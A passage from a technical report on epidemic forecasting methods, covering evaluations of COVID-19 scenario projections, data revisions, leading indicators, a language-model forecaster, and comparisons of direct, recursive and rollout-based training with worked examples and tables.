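Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, tried to separate these two kinds of error. The Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project of the Forecast Hub, published 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks under four scenarios. In most rounds, the scenarios combined two levels of each of two uncertain factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant.

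The organisers chose the two levels so that the true value would usually fall between them. It did for 14 of the 19 factors that Howerton and colleagues could check against national data. They lacked the data to check the assumptions about NPIs.

New variants caused more trouble. In seven of the 14 rounds, the dominant variant changed in a way that the scenarios did not include. These variants emerged an average of 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16 weeks). The projections were published an average of five weeks after the scenarios were agreed, which used up part of the time before a new variant emerged. When Omicron emerged, the Hub cancelled a round before releasing it.

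To isolate errors in the models, Howerton and colleagues left out all weeks after an unanticipated variant had reached half of national infections, which removed 79 of 400 projection weeks. For the other weeks, they kept only the scenarios closest to what had happened. The assumptions in those scenarios were roughly right, so most of the remaining error should come from the models.

The models were still overconfident. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 78 to 80% of outcomes across cases, admissions and deaths, while a typical individual model's contained only 40 to 42%. The paper's abstract describes the coverage as near target levels, which overstates even the ensemble's performance.

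The projections did have skill. Howerton and colleagues compared the ensemble's WIS with two alternatives, persistence from the start of the projection and the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts:

| Target | WIS relative to persistence | WIS relative to four-week forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 0.42 | 2.04 |

Values below 1 mean that the projections did better. They were clearly more accurate than persistence, but much less accurate than the four-week forecasts that teams renewed every week. The four-week forecasts had an advantage because they used more recent data for most of the period. The comparison also shows how much accuracy a forecaster loses by committing to a long horizon instead of updating. The ensemble correctly identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising.

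Realistic assumptions do not guarantee accurate projections. For Delta, two rounds of projections in 2021 used ranges that included most later estimates of how easily the variant spread, but they missed both the timing and the size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection waned faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour after a quiet early summer. For Omicron, early data from South Africa helped the organisers choose realistic assumptions, and the projections followed the wave well for three months. They also outperformed the four-week forecasts for cases and admissions.

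Errors from wrong assumptions cannot be fully separated from errors in the models. If they could, the most realistic scenarios should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, the two kinds of error may have partly cancelled out.

### Why sudden changes matter more at long horizons

A regime change is a lasting shift in how fast a disease spreads, for example because a new variant takes over or a lockdown begins. If such changes come at random, once every 60 days on average, the chance of at least one within h days is

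1 − e^(−h/60)

The rate of one regime change every 60 days is an assumption, but any constant rate gives the same pattern. At the assumed rate, the chance of a regime change during a one-day forecast is under 2%, so next-day scores hardly reflect these changes.

A change in transmission also takes time to appear in the case count. The table uses an assumed delay of ten days. Its last column shows how far a forecast overshoots if it keeps the town's growth factor at 1.10 when a change immediately after the forecast origin lowers the true factor to 1.05.

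| Horizon | Chance of a change | Chance that a change has reached the case count | Overshoot after an immediate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 days | 21% | 6% | 20% |
| 21 days | 30% | 17% | 67% |
| 28 days | 37% | 26% | 131% |

A regime change is therefore more likely over a long horizon, and it causes more error. Because a change takes ten days to affect the counts, one that occurs after a one-week forecast is made cannot affect that forecast's accuracy, while a four-week forecast has a one in four chance of missing a change that affects the counts by its target date.

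Real changes are not purely random, because governments tend to impose restrictions when cases are climbing, and people become more careful without being told. A change is therefore probably more likely than average during a surge. This could be one reason the 20-day forecasts for the Austin area overshot so badly when hospitalisations were rising.

### Recent data that later change

The forecaster may not even have accurate data for the days just before the forecast origin, because of late reports and corrections. Suppose the latest daily count is 10% too low because some reports haven't arrived, and the forecaster estimates weekly growth by comparing it with a complete count from a week earlier. The missing reports lower both the starting level and the estimated growth, so the forecast is 19% too low one week ahead, 34% too low at three weeks and 41% too low at four.

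McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, examined how such revisions affect tests of forecasting models. Their sources behaved very differently:

| Source | Usual delay | Later revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases | 1 day | Frequent and unpredictable |
| Survey of symptoms in the community | 2 days | Rare |
| Medical insurance claims | 3 to 5 days | Large but fairly regular |

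Reported cases around Charlotte, North Carolina, showed a spike in autumn 2020 until a major correction on 19 October removed it and changed all the earlier data. A model run before that date would have used the uncorrected data.

To test the models fairly, McDonald and colleagues trained and ran each one on the version of the data available on each forecast date. When they repeated the experiments with the final, corrected data, accuracy appeared as much as 10% better than it would have been in real use. The final data also changed the models' ranking. Two indicators based on insurance claims performed about equally well with the corrected data, but one was clearly better with the original data because its early values needed less revision.

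### What leading indicators add at each horizon

McDonald and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether signals that should change before the case count does can improve forecasts. They tested five: three measures of doctor visits from insurance claims, a survey that asked people whether they knew someone ill in their community, and Google searches for loss of smell or taste. Such signals can reveal infections that have already happened but aren't yet in the case count, though they provide no information from after the forecast origin.

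The basic model used the current weekly average case rate and those from one and two weeks earlier to predict the average for a week ending seven to 21 days ahead. McDonald and colleagues then added past values of one indicator at a time. They tested the models on 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020, retraining them for every forecast date.

Most of the indicators made the forecasts more accurate, but the gains generally shrank as the horizon grew. At best, the models' average WIS was about 20% lower than that of persistence, and this advantage narrowed to about 10% at the longest horizons. We would expect this pattern if a signal runs only days ahead of the case count. The community survey, however, still clearly improved the forecasts at 21 days.

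McDonald and colleagues also checked whether any extra input, even an uninformative one, would have helped, perhaps by making the model more cautious. When they replaced each indicator with random values drawn from its own history, the gains essentially disappeared, so the indicators contained useful information.

They helped most when cases were flat or falling, though, and some made forecasts worse when cases were rising. Only the Google searches improved the average forecast during rises. That result may be too favourable, because the test assumed no delay, whereas Google published the data at least a week late in 2020. A week's delay might have removed much of the early warning.

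### PandemicLLM: policy and variant news as text

Reports about a new variant often appear before there are enough numbers to train a model on its effects. In *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to use this information directly. They built their system, PandemicLLM, by further training Meta's language model LLaMA2 on descriptions of the pandemic in US states. Each description is about 300 words long and covers the state's population and health system, its current policies and how they differ from the previous week's, recent trends in cases and vaccination, and the known properties and prevalence of circulating variants. A small recurrent network adds recent hospitalisation figures in numerical form.

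PandemicLLM doesn't predict a number of patients. It chooses one of five categories for the trend in hospitalisations, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase, and gives a probability for each. Du and colleagues tested it on all 50 states over 16 weeks from September 2022. They compared it with several numerical models and with PrevTrend, a simple baseline that uses the latest distribution of states across the five categories. The table shows how often each method chose the right category:

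| Model | 1 week | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| PandemicLLM, 70 billion parameters | 57.1% | 48.6% |
| PandemicLLM, 13 billion parameters | 56.0% | 46.4% |
| PandemicLLM, 7 billion parameters | 55.4% | 45.4% |
| Gated recurrent unit (a relative of the LSTM) | 46.8% | 37.8% |
| LSTM | 41.9% | 36.2% |
| ARIMA | 41.6% | 36.7% |
| PrevTrend | 47.1% | 34.3% |

PandemicLLM, like every other method, was less accurate at three weeks than at one. But its lead over PrevTrend grew, from 10 percentage points to 14 for the largest version. Most numerical models did worse than PrevTrend at one week and slightly better at three. As with the Forecast Hub's death forecasts, accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, while skill relative to the baseline rose.

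These scores don't show how much the text contributed, because the numerical models differed from PandemicLLM in design as well as having no information about policies or variants. Adding the small network for hospitalisation figures raised PandemicLLM's accuracy by 17 to 24%, about as much as its lead over the other methods, so much of that lead may come from how the model handles numbers.

In another test, Du and colleagues compared three-week predictions with and without information about a new variant, BQ.1. This descendant of Omicron began to spread in the United States in October 2022 and was dominant by December. An official report on its properties appeared on 27 October, and they added the description to the model's input that same week, without retraining the model. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the information reduced a weighted squared error by 28.2% on average and made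 the predictions 20.1% more confident. The smaller version benefited less.

This is evidence that a text description can help with a variant that was absent from the training data, but it comes from one change of variant in one winter. BQ.1 also took weeks to become dominant, so a report from late October was still useful for forecasts of November and December. PandemicLLM's text inputs contained no information about variants that nobody had detected, and their policy descriptions covered the rules in force at the forecast origin, not those that governments would adopt during the next three weeks.

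## Predicting each horizon directly instead of step by step

In direct forecasting, a forecaster who wants to know the case count in 21 days trains a model to predict that count directly. Each training example pairs a lookback window with the count 21 days after the window ends. Because the model never takes its own predictions as input, it has no exposure bias and can't compound its errors from one day to the next. Direct forecasting needs more training data than recursive forecasting, and separate forecasts for each day don't necessarily combine into a usable forecast of the whole wave.

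### One model per horizon, or one model for all

Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues (2011), in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting*, write out the main methods in a common notation. Let y(t) be the count on day t, ŷ a prediction and d the length of the lookback window. Recursive forecasting uses one function f again and again:

ŷ(t+1) = f( y(t), y(t−1), …, y(t−d+1) )

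ŷ(t+2) = f( ŷ(t+1), y(t), …, y(t−d+2) )

The first form of direct forecasting trains a separate function for each horizon h, always on observed values:

ŷ(t+h) = f_h( y(t), y(t−1), …, y(t−d+1) )

The second form, multi-output forecasting, trains one function that returns all H horizons together:

( ŷ(t+1), …, ŷ(t+H) ) = F( y(t), y(t−1), …, y(t−d+1) )

For a 21-day forecast, recursion runs one model 21 times, the first direct form runs 21 models once each, and the multi-output form runs one model once. Forecasters can also combine these approaches, for example by using three models that each predict one week.

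Using a separate model for each horizon can produce what Ben Taieb and colleagues call a broken curve. The model for day 15 is fitted independently of the model for day 14, so the forecast may zigzag from day to day for no epidemiological reason. A multi-output model usually gives a smoother curve because its horizons share most of their parameters, but the same structure then has to work for both tomorrow's forecast and next month's.

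Earlier comparisons of these methods had contradicted one another. When Ben Taieb and colleagues tested them on 111 series from the NN5 forecasting competition, the multi-output methods did best. The researchers fitted small local models to similar past windows, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. The survey *Forecasting* calls the choice of method an empirical question and advises forecasters to make it part of model selection.

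### Bias, variance and the usual argument

The textbook argument is that recursion is biased but stable, while direct forecasting is unbiased but varies more with the training data. In their 2025 paper on error decomposition, Green and colleagues test this by splitting the expected squared error into three parts:

expected squared error = noise + structural gap + estimation variance

Noise is the variation that even a perfect forecaster could not predict. The structural gap is the extra error that a method's best forecast would still have with unlimited data. Estimation variance is the further error from fitting the model to a limited sample.

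For recursion, they show that the estimation variance at horizon h is roughly the one-step variance multiplied by a factor T_h. The shock model from earlier in the report makes this factor easy to calculate. Let x be the gap between daily cases and their long-run average, and let it shrink by a factor a each day apart from random shocks. The recursive forecast for h days ahead multiplies today's gap by a^h. If the estimate of a is wrong by a small amount δ, then a^h is wrong by about h × a^(h−1) × δ, and squaring gives

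T_h = h² × a^(2(h−1))

The matching factor for a direct model follows from formulas in Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*. For this model it is

1 + 3a² + 5a⁴ + … + (2h−1) × a^(2(h−1))

With a = 0.95 and a large sample, the two methods multiply the one-day estimation variance as follows:

| Horizon | Recursive | Direct |
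|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1 |
| 7 days | 26 | 33 |
| 14 days | 52 | 84 |
| 21 days | 57 | 127 |
| 28 days | 49 | 156 |

Recursion greatly amplifies estimation error, and direct forecasting amplifies it even more. Somalwar and colleagues prove that this holds for any stable linear system if the forecaster observes its full state and uses a model of the correct form. The two amplification factors become equal as a approaches 1.

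Green and colleagues also give a simple formula for the direct model's variance, which assumes that errors at successive forecast origins are independent. At 21 days, the formula gives a factor of 9 instead of 127, which makes direct forecasting look much more stable than recursion. The assumption fails here because 21-day forecasts from neighbouring days share 20 days of shocks.

The difference between the methods can still be small. With 100 observations, the one-day estimation variance is about 1% of the variance of a single shock. At 21 days, the noise variance is 9.1 times the shock variance, and estimation adds 0.6 times the shock variance for recursive forecasts and 1.3 times for direct forecasts. The direct forecast's typical error is therefore about 4% larger, though the gap would be wider for a model with many more parameters.

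### Can a linear one-day model match a direct one?

Green and colleagues state that linear models have no difference in structural gap, whatever the data. Their proof uses a model with two past values:

ŷ(t+1) = b₁ × y(t) + b₂ × y(t−1)

Feeding the prediction back in gives the two-day forecast:

ŷ(t+2) = b₁ × ŷ(t+1) + b₂ × y(t) = (b₁² + b₂) × y(t) + b₁b₂ × y(t−1)

Suppose the best direct two-day model has coefficients α₁ and α₂. Recursion can match it if some b₁ and b₂ satisfy b₁² + b₂ = α₁ and b₁b₂ = α₂. Substituting b₂ = α₁ − b₁² into the second equation gives

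b₁³ − α₁b₁ + α₂ = 0

A cubic equation with real coefficients always has at least one real solution, so a match always exists.

With only one past value, a step-by-step model can't always match a direct one. Applying the one-day model ŷ(t+1) = b × y(t) twice gives a two-day coefficient of b², which can't be negative, while a direct model can use any coefficient. Suppose counts rise and fall around their average in a smooth seven-day reporting cycle. The best one-day coefficient is then 0.62 and the best two-day coefficient is −0.22, because a count near the top of the cycle is usually followed two days later by one below average. The step-by-step model gives a two-day coefficient of about 0.39, which has the wrong sign.

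Using two past values removes this obstacle for forecasts two days ahead. But training the model to forecast one day ahead may still not find the right coefficients, and coefficients that work for day 2 may not work for day 21.

Reporting noise shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the true gap from the average shrinks by a factor of 0.95 a day, and 20% of the variance in reported counts is reporting noise. A model that uses only the latest count will learn a one-day coefficient of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The table shows how much of today's reported gap each method expects to remain:

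| Horizon | One-day model, run recursively | Best direct model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 76% | 76% |
| 7 days | 15% | 56% |
| 14 days | 2% | 39% |
| 21 days | 0.3% | 27% |

The one-day model correctly discounts today's count because part of it is noise. But recursion repeats that discount at every step, even though the predictions it feeds back contain no new reporting noise. A direct model applies the discount only once. A longer lookback window or smoothed counts would reduce the problem by averaging out some of the noise.

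Somalwar and colleagues prove that, for linear systems the forecaster observes only partly, direct forecasting with unlimited data has an error no higher than that of a one-step model run recursively. The one-step model's bias can make forecasts fade too slowly as well as too fast. In one of their examples, the system's long-run decay factor is 0.9 per step, but the one-step model's fitted factor is 0.99, so its forecasts persist far too long.

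Green and colleagues' simulations fit this account. Direct forecasting tended to do better than recursion when measurement noise dominated, and worse when real shocks were large compared with the noise. Raw daily case counts are closer to the noise-dominated case because of their backlogs and weekday effects.

### Nonlinear models and a two-step test

Recursion can also have the smaller structural gap, because applying a nonlinear function twice produces a more complicated function. Green and colleagues illustrate this by adding a product term to the one-step model:

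ŷ(t+1) = b₁ × y(t) + b₂ × y(t−1) + b₃ × y(t) × y(t−1)

Their paper prints the first two coefficients of the two-step forecast as b₁ + b₂² and 2b₁b₂, which is a mistake. Working through the substitution gives:

| Term | Coefficient after two steps |
|---|---|
| y(t) | b₁² + b₂ |
| y(t−1) | b₁b₂ |
| y(t) × y(t−1) | b₃(b₁ + b₂) |
| y(t)² | b₁b₃ |
| y(t)² × y(t−1) | b₃² |

When b₃ = 0, the corrected coefficients reduce to those of the linear model, as they must, but the printed ones don't. The paper's appendix repeats the misprint when it describes a simulation comparing the two methods, so the simulation's results may also be wrong.

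The qualitative argument still holds after the correction. Recursion turns three parameters into a function with five terms, whereas a direct model of the original form has only three terms. If the real two-day relation contains squared terms, recursion may come closer to it. However, a forecaster could add the two extra terms to the direct model, so recursion has this advantage only if the direct model keeps the simpler form.

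Green and colleagues then compared the methods on two-step-ahead forecasts of readings from an electrical transformer. Both networks took the last 50 readings as input and had a single hidden layer of only two units, to limit what they could learn. Over 50 random starts, the recursive network had lower error on both training and test data once it had enough examples. Its test error also varied more from one start to the next at every sample size. Both results are the opposite of the textbook pattern.

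The test provides little evidence about one-day models, though, because the researchers trained the recursive network on its two-step error instead of the usual one-step error. The recursive network is also more flexible than the direct one because it uses its tiny hidden layer twice, an advantage that would probably shrink in larger networks.

### How many training examples remain

A direct model needs an observed outcome for every training window, so a long horizon uses up data. The number of examples from a single series is

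observations − lookback − horizon + 1

Lyu and colleagues found that their directly trained models mostly did worse than persistence. They used 100 observations and a lookback of 12, which on daily data leaves 88 examples at a horizon of one day and 61 at 28 days. Keeping the last 20 observations for choosing between versions of the model reduces these numbers to 68 and 41.

The 61 examples contain less information than 61 independent examples would, because they overlap. Neighbouring examples share 11 of their 12 input days and 27 of the 28 days over which the epidemic develops. After the first lookback window, 88 days remain, enough for only three non-overlapping 28-day periods. Pooling the 50 states and Washington, DC, gives 3,111 examples, but they all cover the same three months, and the epidemic rises and falls at the same time in many states.

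Training examples are also older for longer horizons. The last complete example for a 28-day model starts 28 days before the forecast origin. If a faster variant took over two weeks ago, a one-day model has 14 days of examples from the new conditions, while the 28-day model has none. The 28-day model's input window includes the recent rise, but the model applies relations learned from examples that began before the variant took over.

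Lyu and colleagues checked whether a longer history would help by doubling it to 200 observations on five datasets. The table shows the root mean squared error of the best method on each, which was the same method both times:

| Data | Best method | 100 observations | 200 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 cases | DLinear | 0.914 | 0.818 |
| US influenza-like illness | STGCN, a graph network | 0.824 | 0.811 |
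| US COVID-19 admissions | ARIMA | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Italian COVID-19 cases | Persistence | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| US admissions for respiratory syncytial virus | TusoAI's program without spatial code | 0.687 | 0.711 |

Two of the three directly trained winners improved, and one got worse. A longer history provides more examples, but the older ones may come from a time when the epidemic behaved differently.

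### Influenza one to four weeks ahead

Seasonal influenza offers decades of data, which gives direct models better conditions than a new pandemic does. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, used about 20 years of weekly figures on influenza-like illness from ten US regions. They trained models on the earlier years and tested them on later ones. The table gives the mean squared error of selected models:

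| Model | Method | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiFoundationCore | Direct | 0.118 | 0.627 |
| LSTM | Recursive | 0.121 | 0.829 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on influenza admissions | Direct | 0.124 | 0.678 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on M4 | Direct | 0.130 | 0.677 |
| LSTM | Direct | 0.145 | 0.735 |
| ARIMA | Recursive | 0.145 | 1.981 |
| Chronos-T5-base | Recursive | 0.151 | 1.247 |
| TimesNet | Direct | 0.278 | 1.155 |

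MultiFoundationCore, the researchers' own system, combines the forecasts of several other models and ranked first at both horizons. The best recursive model, the LSTM, came second of 26 entries at week 1 but was well behind the leading direct models at week 4. PatchTST is a transformer (a network that weighs different parts of its input against each other) that reads a time series in short segments. M4 is a collection of about 100,000 time series from many fields.

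The only close comparison of the two methods is between the two LSTMs, which had the same 52-week lookback, learning rate and number of training steps. The recursive LSTM had 17% lower squared error at week 1, but the direct LSTM had 2% lower squared error at week 2, 7% lower at week 3 and 11% lower at week 4. The week 4 difference is about 6% in root mean squared error. Error still grew steeply with the horizon for both methods.

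Most of the other gaps in the table have additional causes. Jafari and colleagues trained the LSTMs and PatchTST on influenza data but ran Chronos, a foundation model, without that training. They also label the Chronos-Bolt versions recursive, although they describe that design in their appendix as producing several steps directly. The recursive LSTM beat five direct models at week 4, including TimesNet, so architecture and training mattered at least as much as the choice between recursive and direct forecasting. The comparison has no persistence baseline, so these errors don't measure skill.

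Pretraining on hospital admissions lowered PatchTST's week-4 error from 0.722 to 0.678. The admissions data cover only about the last three influenza seasons. If the pretraining included admissions from the test period, some of that gain came from information a real forecaster would not have had.

The direct LSTM is probably weak at week 1 because one model has to predict all the horizons. Training minimizes the squared error over the four weeks together, and week 4 contributes about five times as much to that error as week 1. When the researchers trained models for week 1 alone, the error fell from 0.322 to 0.158 for one convolutional network and from 0.162 to 0.132 for iTransformer, another transformer. PatchTST's error hardly changed. A forecaster could therefore use a separate model for the first week and a multi-output model for the rest.

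*Forecasting Flu Activity in the United States*, an earlier comparison, found a similar crossover. An autoregressive model using the last four weeks of data gave the best one-week forecasts, but kernel conditional density estimation (KCDE) was best at longer horizons. KCDE looks for similar past situations and estimates a separate distribution for each future week. It took more than four hours to produce its forecasts, compared with 2.6 minutes for the autoregressive model.

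### What separate horizons lose

A hospital may need to know when admissions will peak, how high they will go or how many patients will arrive over three weeks. These questions concern the whole path of the epidemic, and accurate forecasts for each date don't answer them. Suppose three courses are equally likely:

| Course | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early peak | 400 | 200 | 200 |
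| Middle peak | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Late peak | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Average | 267 | 267 | 267 |

The average forecast is correct for every week but has no peak, although every possible course reaches 400. Giving a distribution for each week doesn't solve the problem. Each week's correct distribution has a one-in-three chance of 400, but drawing the three weeks independently produces an impossible course 56% of the time, with no peak in 30% of draws and two or three peak weeks in 26%.

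Multi-output models can still have this problem. Ben Taieb and colleagues credit them with preserving the dependence between future values, but training on squared error still pushes the forecast at each horizon toward the average for that horizon. In this example, the forecast that minimizes squared error is 267 at all three horizons.

Totals have the same problem. Forecasts of each day's mean add up to the correct mean for the total, but the total's uncertainty depends on how the daily errors are correlated. In the shock model with a = 1, the standard deviation of a 21-day total is 57.5 times that of a single shock. Treating the 21 daily errors as independent gives 15.2 times, which would make the prediction interval almost four times too narrow.

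A recursive forecast produces whole paths if each step feeds back a random draw instead of an average. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, estimated how much influenza activity changes from one week to the next, giving more weight to past seasons with a similar level in the same calendar week. They drew a change at random, added it to the current level, and repeated this until the end of the season. Thousands of these paths gave them distributions for the week and height of the peak. The CDC ranked their system, which combined this method with others, as the most accurate of 14 in the 2015/16 season.

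Forecasters who predict each horizon separately can add the dependence between horizons afterwards. *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles* describes doing this with KCDE. The researchers joined the separate weekly distributions with a copula, a function that specifies how strongly different weeks tend to be high or low together. They then simulated 100,000 paths and read the onset, peak week and peak height from each. Influpaint avoids this step by generating all the remaining weeks of a season together.

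If only one quantity matters, a model can predict it directly, without forecasting each step along the way. Hssayeni and colleagues did this with a county-level LSTM trained on two-week totals. However, their model can't predict the peak date or the three-week total without further training.

### What direct training cannot repair

A direct 28-day model doesn't need future mobility or policy data because it uses only values from before the forecast origin. The forecaster no longer has to guess future values for these inputs, but still doesn't know what they will be. Suppose again that the town is equally likely to close its schools, which leads to 330 cases on day 28, or leave them open, which leads to 2,550. The lookback window contains the same data either way, so the model gives the same forecast. If it minimizes expected squared error, it forecasts 1,440 cases, which is wrong by 1,110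 whatever the town decides.

Direct training captures how governments and the public usually responded in the past. If steep rises in the training data often led to restrictions, a 28-day model will learn that steep rises tend to level off, even with no policy data. This can make its forecasts more accurate on average than a simple extrapolation. But the learned pattern causes errors when the response changes, for example if a government that closed schools in earlier waves keeps them open.

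The epidemic's own randomness also remains. In the shock model, a perfect direct forecast has exactly the same error as a perfect recursive one.

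## Training step-by-step forecasters on their own predictions

Direct forecasting avoids feeding a model its own predictions, but its forecasts for different horizons can fail to form a coherent epidemic path. Forecasters can instead keep the step-by-step approach and train the model on inputs like those it receives in a rollout, when it forecasts from its own predictions. Jafari and colleagues attribute the drop in performance of step-by-step influenza models at three and four weeks to errors that build up as the models reuse noisy predictions. Training on rollouts should reduce that build-up, but the clearest evidence that it does comes from outside epidemiology.

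### Four training procedures

Teacher forcing is the standard way to train a one-day model:

1. Take a window of true counts and predict the next day.
2. Compare the prediction with the true count.
3. Move the window forward a day by adding the true count, whatever the model predicted.
4. Repeat over the training data, and adjust the parameters to reduce the average error.

Teacher forcing keeps training stable because an early mistake can't spoil later inputs. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) gives this reason for using it, although the paper's main results come from models trained with scheduled sampling.

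Scheduled sampling mixes true and predicted inputs:

1. Start from a window of true counts and predict the next day.
2. With probability p, add the true count to the window. Otherwise, add the prediction.
3. Continue for several days, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error over all of them.
4. Begin training with p at or near 1 and lower it gradually.

According to *Flipped Classroom* (2022), Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 to caption images. *SMORE* (2026) applies it to simulations of physical systems, which rely increasingly on free-running rollouts as p falls.

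Unrolled training uses no true counts after the starting window:

1. Start from a window of true counts.
2. Predict K steps, feeding each prediction back.
3. Average the squared errors over all K steps.
4. Adjust the parameters, taking into account how each one affects later predictions through earlier ones.

Lee, Menne and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Neural Surrogate Architectures for Autoregressive Prediction*, write the loss as

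L = (1/K) × sum over k from 1 to K of (true value at t+k − prediction for t+k)²

With K = 1, this is teacher forcing.

A forecaster can also add the model's own rollout states to the training set, as in an algorithm called DAgger:

1. Train a one-day model with teacher forcing.
2. Run it on its own predictions from many past dates, and save every window it produces.
3. Pair each saved window with the true count for the following day.
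4. Add these pairs to the training set, retrain the model and repeat.

Each new pair is an ordinary one-day example, so the training algorithm doesn't have to trace effects through a chain of predictions.

### Three days in the town

Suppose a model for the town of 100,000 multiplies the latest count by a single number w, which starts at 1.10. Training covers days 8 to 10, when the town reported 190, 200 and 204 cases. Italics mark inputs that the model predicted itself:

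| Method | Input for day 8 | Input for day 9 | Input for day 10 | Predictions | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 177 | 190 | 200 | 195, 209, 220 | 120 |
| Scheduled sampling, one possible draw | 177 | *195* | 200 | 195, 214, 220 | 160 |
| Unrolled training, K = 3 | 177 | *195* | *214* | 195, 214, 236 | 407 |

Training then minimizes the loss over w, which gives 1.047 with teacher forcing and 1.054 with unrolled training. The unrolled value has 45% less squared error over the three-day rollout but 11% more at one day. The two values differ because growth was slowing, which a single multiplier can't represent, so each method reaches a different compromise. If cases grew by a constant factor apart from random shocks, both methods would find that factor given enough data, and unrolling would bring no benefit.

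Adding rollout states gives the model two new examples. An input of 195 should lead to 200, and an input of 214 should lead to 204. The second example trains the model to predict a 5% fall after a count of 214, although cases in the town rose every day. The example corrects a forecast that was already too high, but the model can't distinguish a forecast of 214 from a real count of 214.

### Partial teacher forcing in Google's epidemic model

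Arık and colleagues used a compromise between true and predicted inputs in their 2020 compartmental model. The model calculates each day's compartments from the previous day's. During training, wherever an observation existed, they gave the model a weighted average:

input = (1 − ν) × true value + ν × predicted value

With ν = 0 this is teacher forcing, and with ν = 1 it is a free rollout. In the town, ν = 0.5 would make the input for day 9 about 192, halfway between the reported 190 and the predicted 195. Scheduled sampling would use one or the other at random. Some compartments, such as infected people without a positive test, have no observations at all, so the model always runs on its own estimates there. (The printed formula would use the true value exactly when it is missing, which must be a slip.)

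Their reason was that using true values during training limits the spread of errors, but using only true values leads to exposure bias. They therefore trained in two stages. In the first, they treated ν as a setting to tune. In the second, called fine-tuning, they set ν to 1 and had the model run on its own predictions over the final stretch of data, which was as long as the planned forecast.

They then removed parts of the system and measured the average absolute error in 14-day forecasts of deaths in US states:

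| Version | 25 May 2020 | 1 June 2020 | 8 June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 32.9 | 23.8 | 26.5 |
| Without fine-tuning | 94.1 | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| Without partial teacher forcing | 792.6 | 1,903.8 | 1,289.7 |
| Standard compartments, no covariates | 87.3 | 76.1 | 71.0 |

Without partial teacher forcing, the error was 24 to 80 times higher and far above that of a much simpler model, which suggests that training failed altogether. The paper doesn't specify what was used instead. If the model ran freely from the start of the data in January, a daily growth factor 2% too high would have inflated its forecast almost 11-fold over four months. If it used pure teacher forcing, exposure bias was extremely damaging. The two explanations have opposite implications for how much true data to use in training, so the result shows only that this system needed partial teacher forcing.

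The fine-tuning result is also ambiguous. During fine-tuning, the model ran on its own predictions, but it also trained on the latest 14 days of data, which the researchers had previously held back to choose between versions of the model. In a fast-changing epidemic, those two weeks of data could account for much of the improvement. Because all these forecasts covered 14 days, the comparison doesn't show whether either step matters more at longer horizons.

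### Why rollout states need their own training

Green and colleagues prove that two models with the same one-day error can produce different rollouts. They take the best possible one-day model and suppose that its first prediction creates a window unlike any in real data. They then change the model's output only for windows of that kind. The two-day forecast changes, but the one-day error stays the same because real data never include such windows. Adding more true histories doesn't help, because they wouldn't include those windows either.

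Training on rollout states fills this gap but can create another problem, because the same numbers may need different answers depending on where they came from. In an example from Green and colleagues, every value in a series equals the value three steps earlier, but the model sees only the last two values:

| Last three values | What the model sees | True next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
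| −1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −1 |
| −1, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | −1 |

After the values 1, 1, the next value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the best forecast under squared error is 0. In a rollout, the window then becomes 1, 0, and the correct next value is 1 whether the value replaced by 0 was 1 or −1. But when 1, 0 is a real observation, the next value is −1. A model trained on both cases with no input to distinguish them will forecast something in between. Tagging each input as observed or predicted solves the problem in this example.

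To test the idea on longer series, Green and colleagues trained small networks that took 20 past values and forecast 20 steps ahead. In scheduled sampling, they lowered the probability of a true input from 1 to 0.2. One of the three series comes from a simulated chaotic system, and the others are readings from weather instruments and an electrical transformer, so none describes an epidemic. Each value in the table is the squared error of a rollout divided by that of a teacher-forced network, so values below 1 are improvements. The columns split the 20 steps into three roughly equal parts.

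| Series | Early steps | Middle steps | Late steps | Late steps, with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic system | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Weather | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

Scheduled sampling reduced late error by about 11% on the chaotic series, and the benefit grew with the horizon. On weather, the reduction was 2%, much smaller than the 11-percentage-point variation between training runs. On the transformer, scheduled sampling made late forecasts 6% worse. Adding tags improved late forecasts instead, but with a spread of 13 points, and raised early error on weather by 58% on average. Epidemic counts resemble the toy example in that recent counts alone don't reveal immunity, behaviour or unreported infections. The experiments did not test whether this makes scheduled sampling help or hurt epidemic forecasts.

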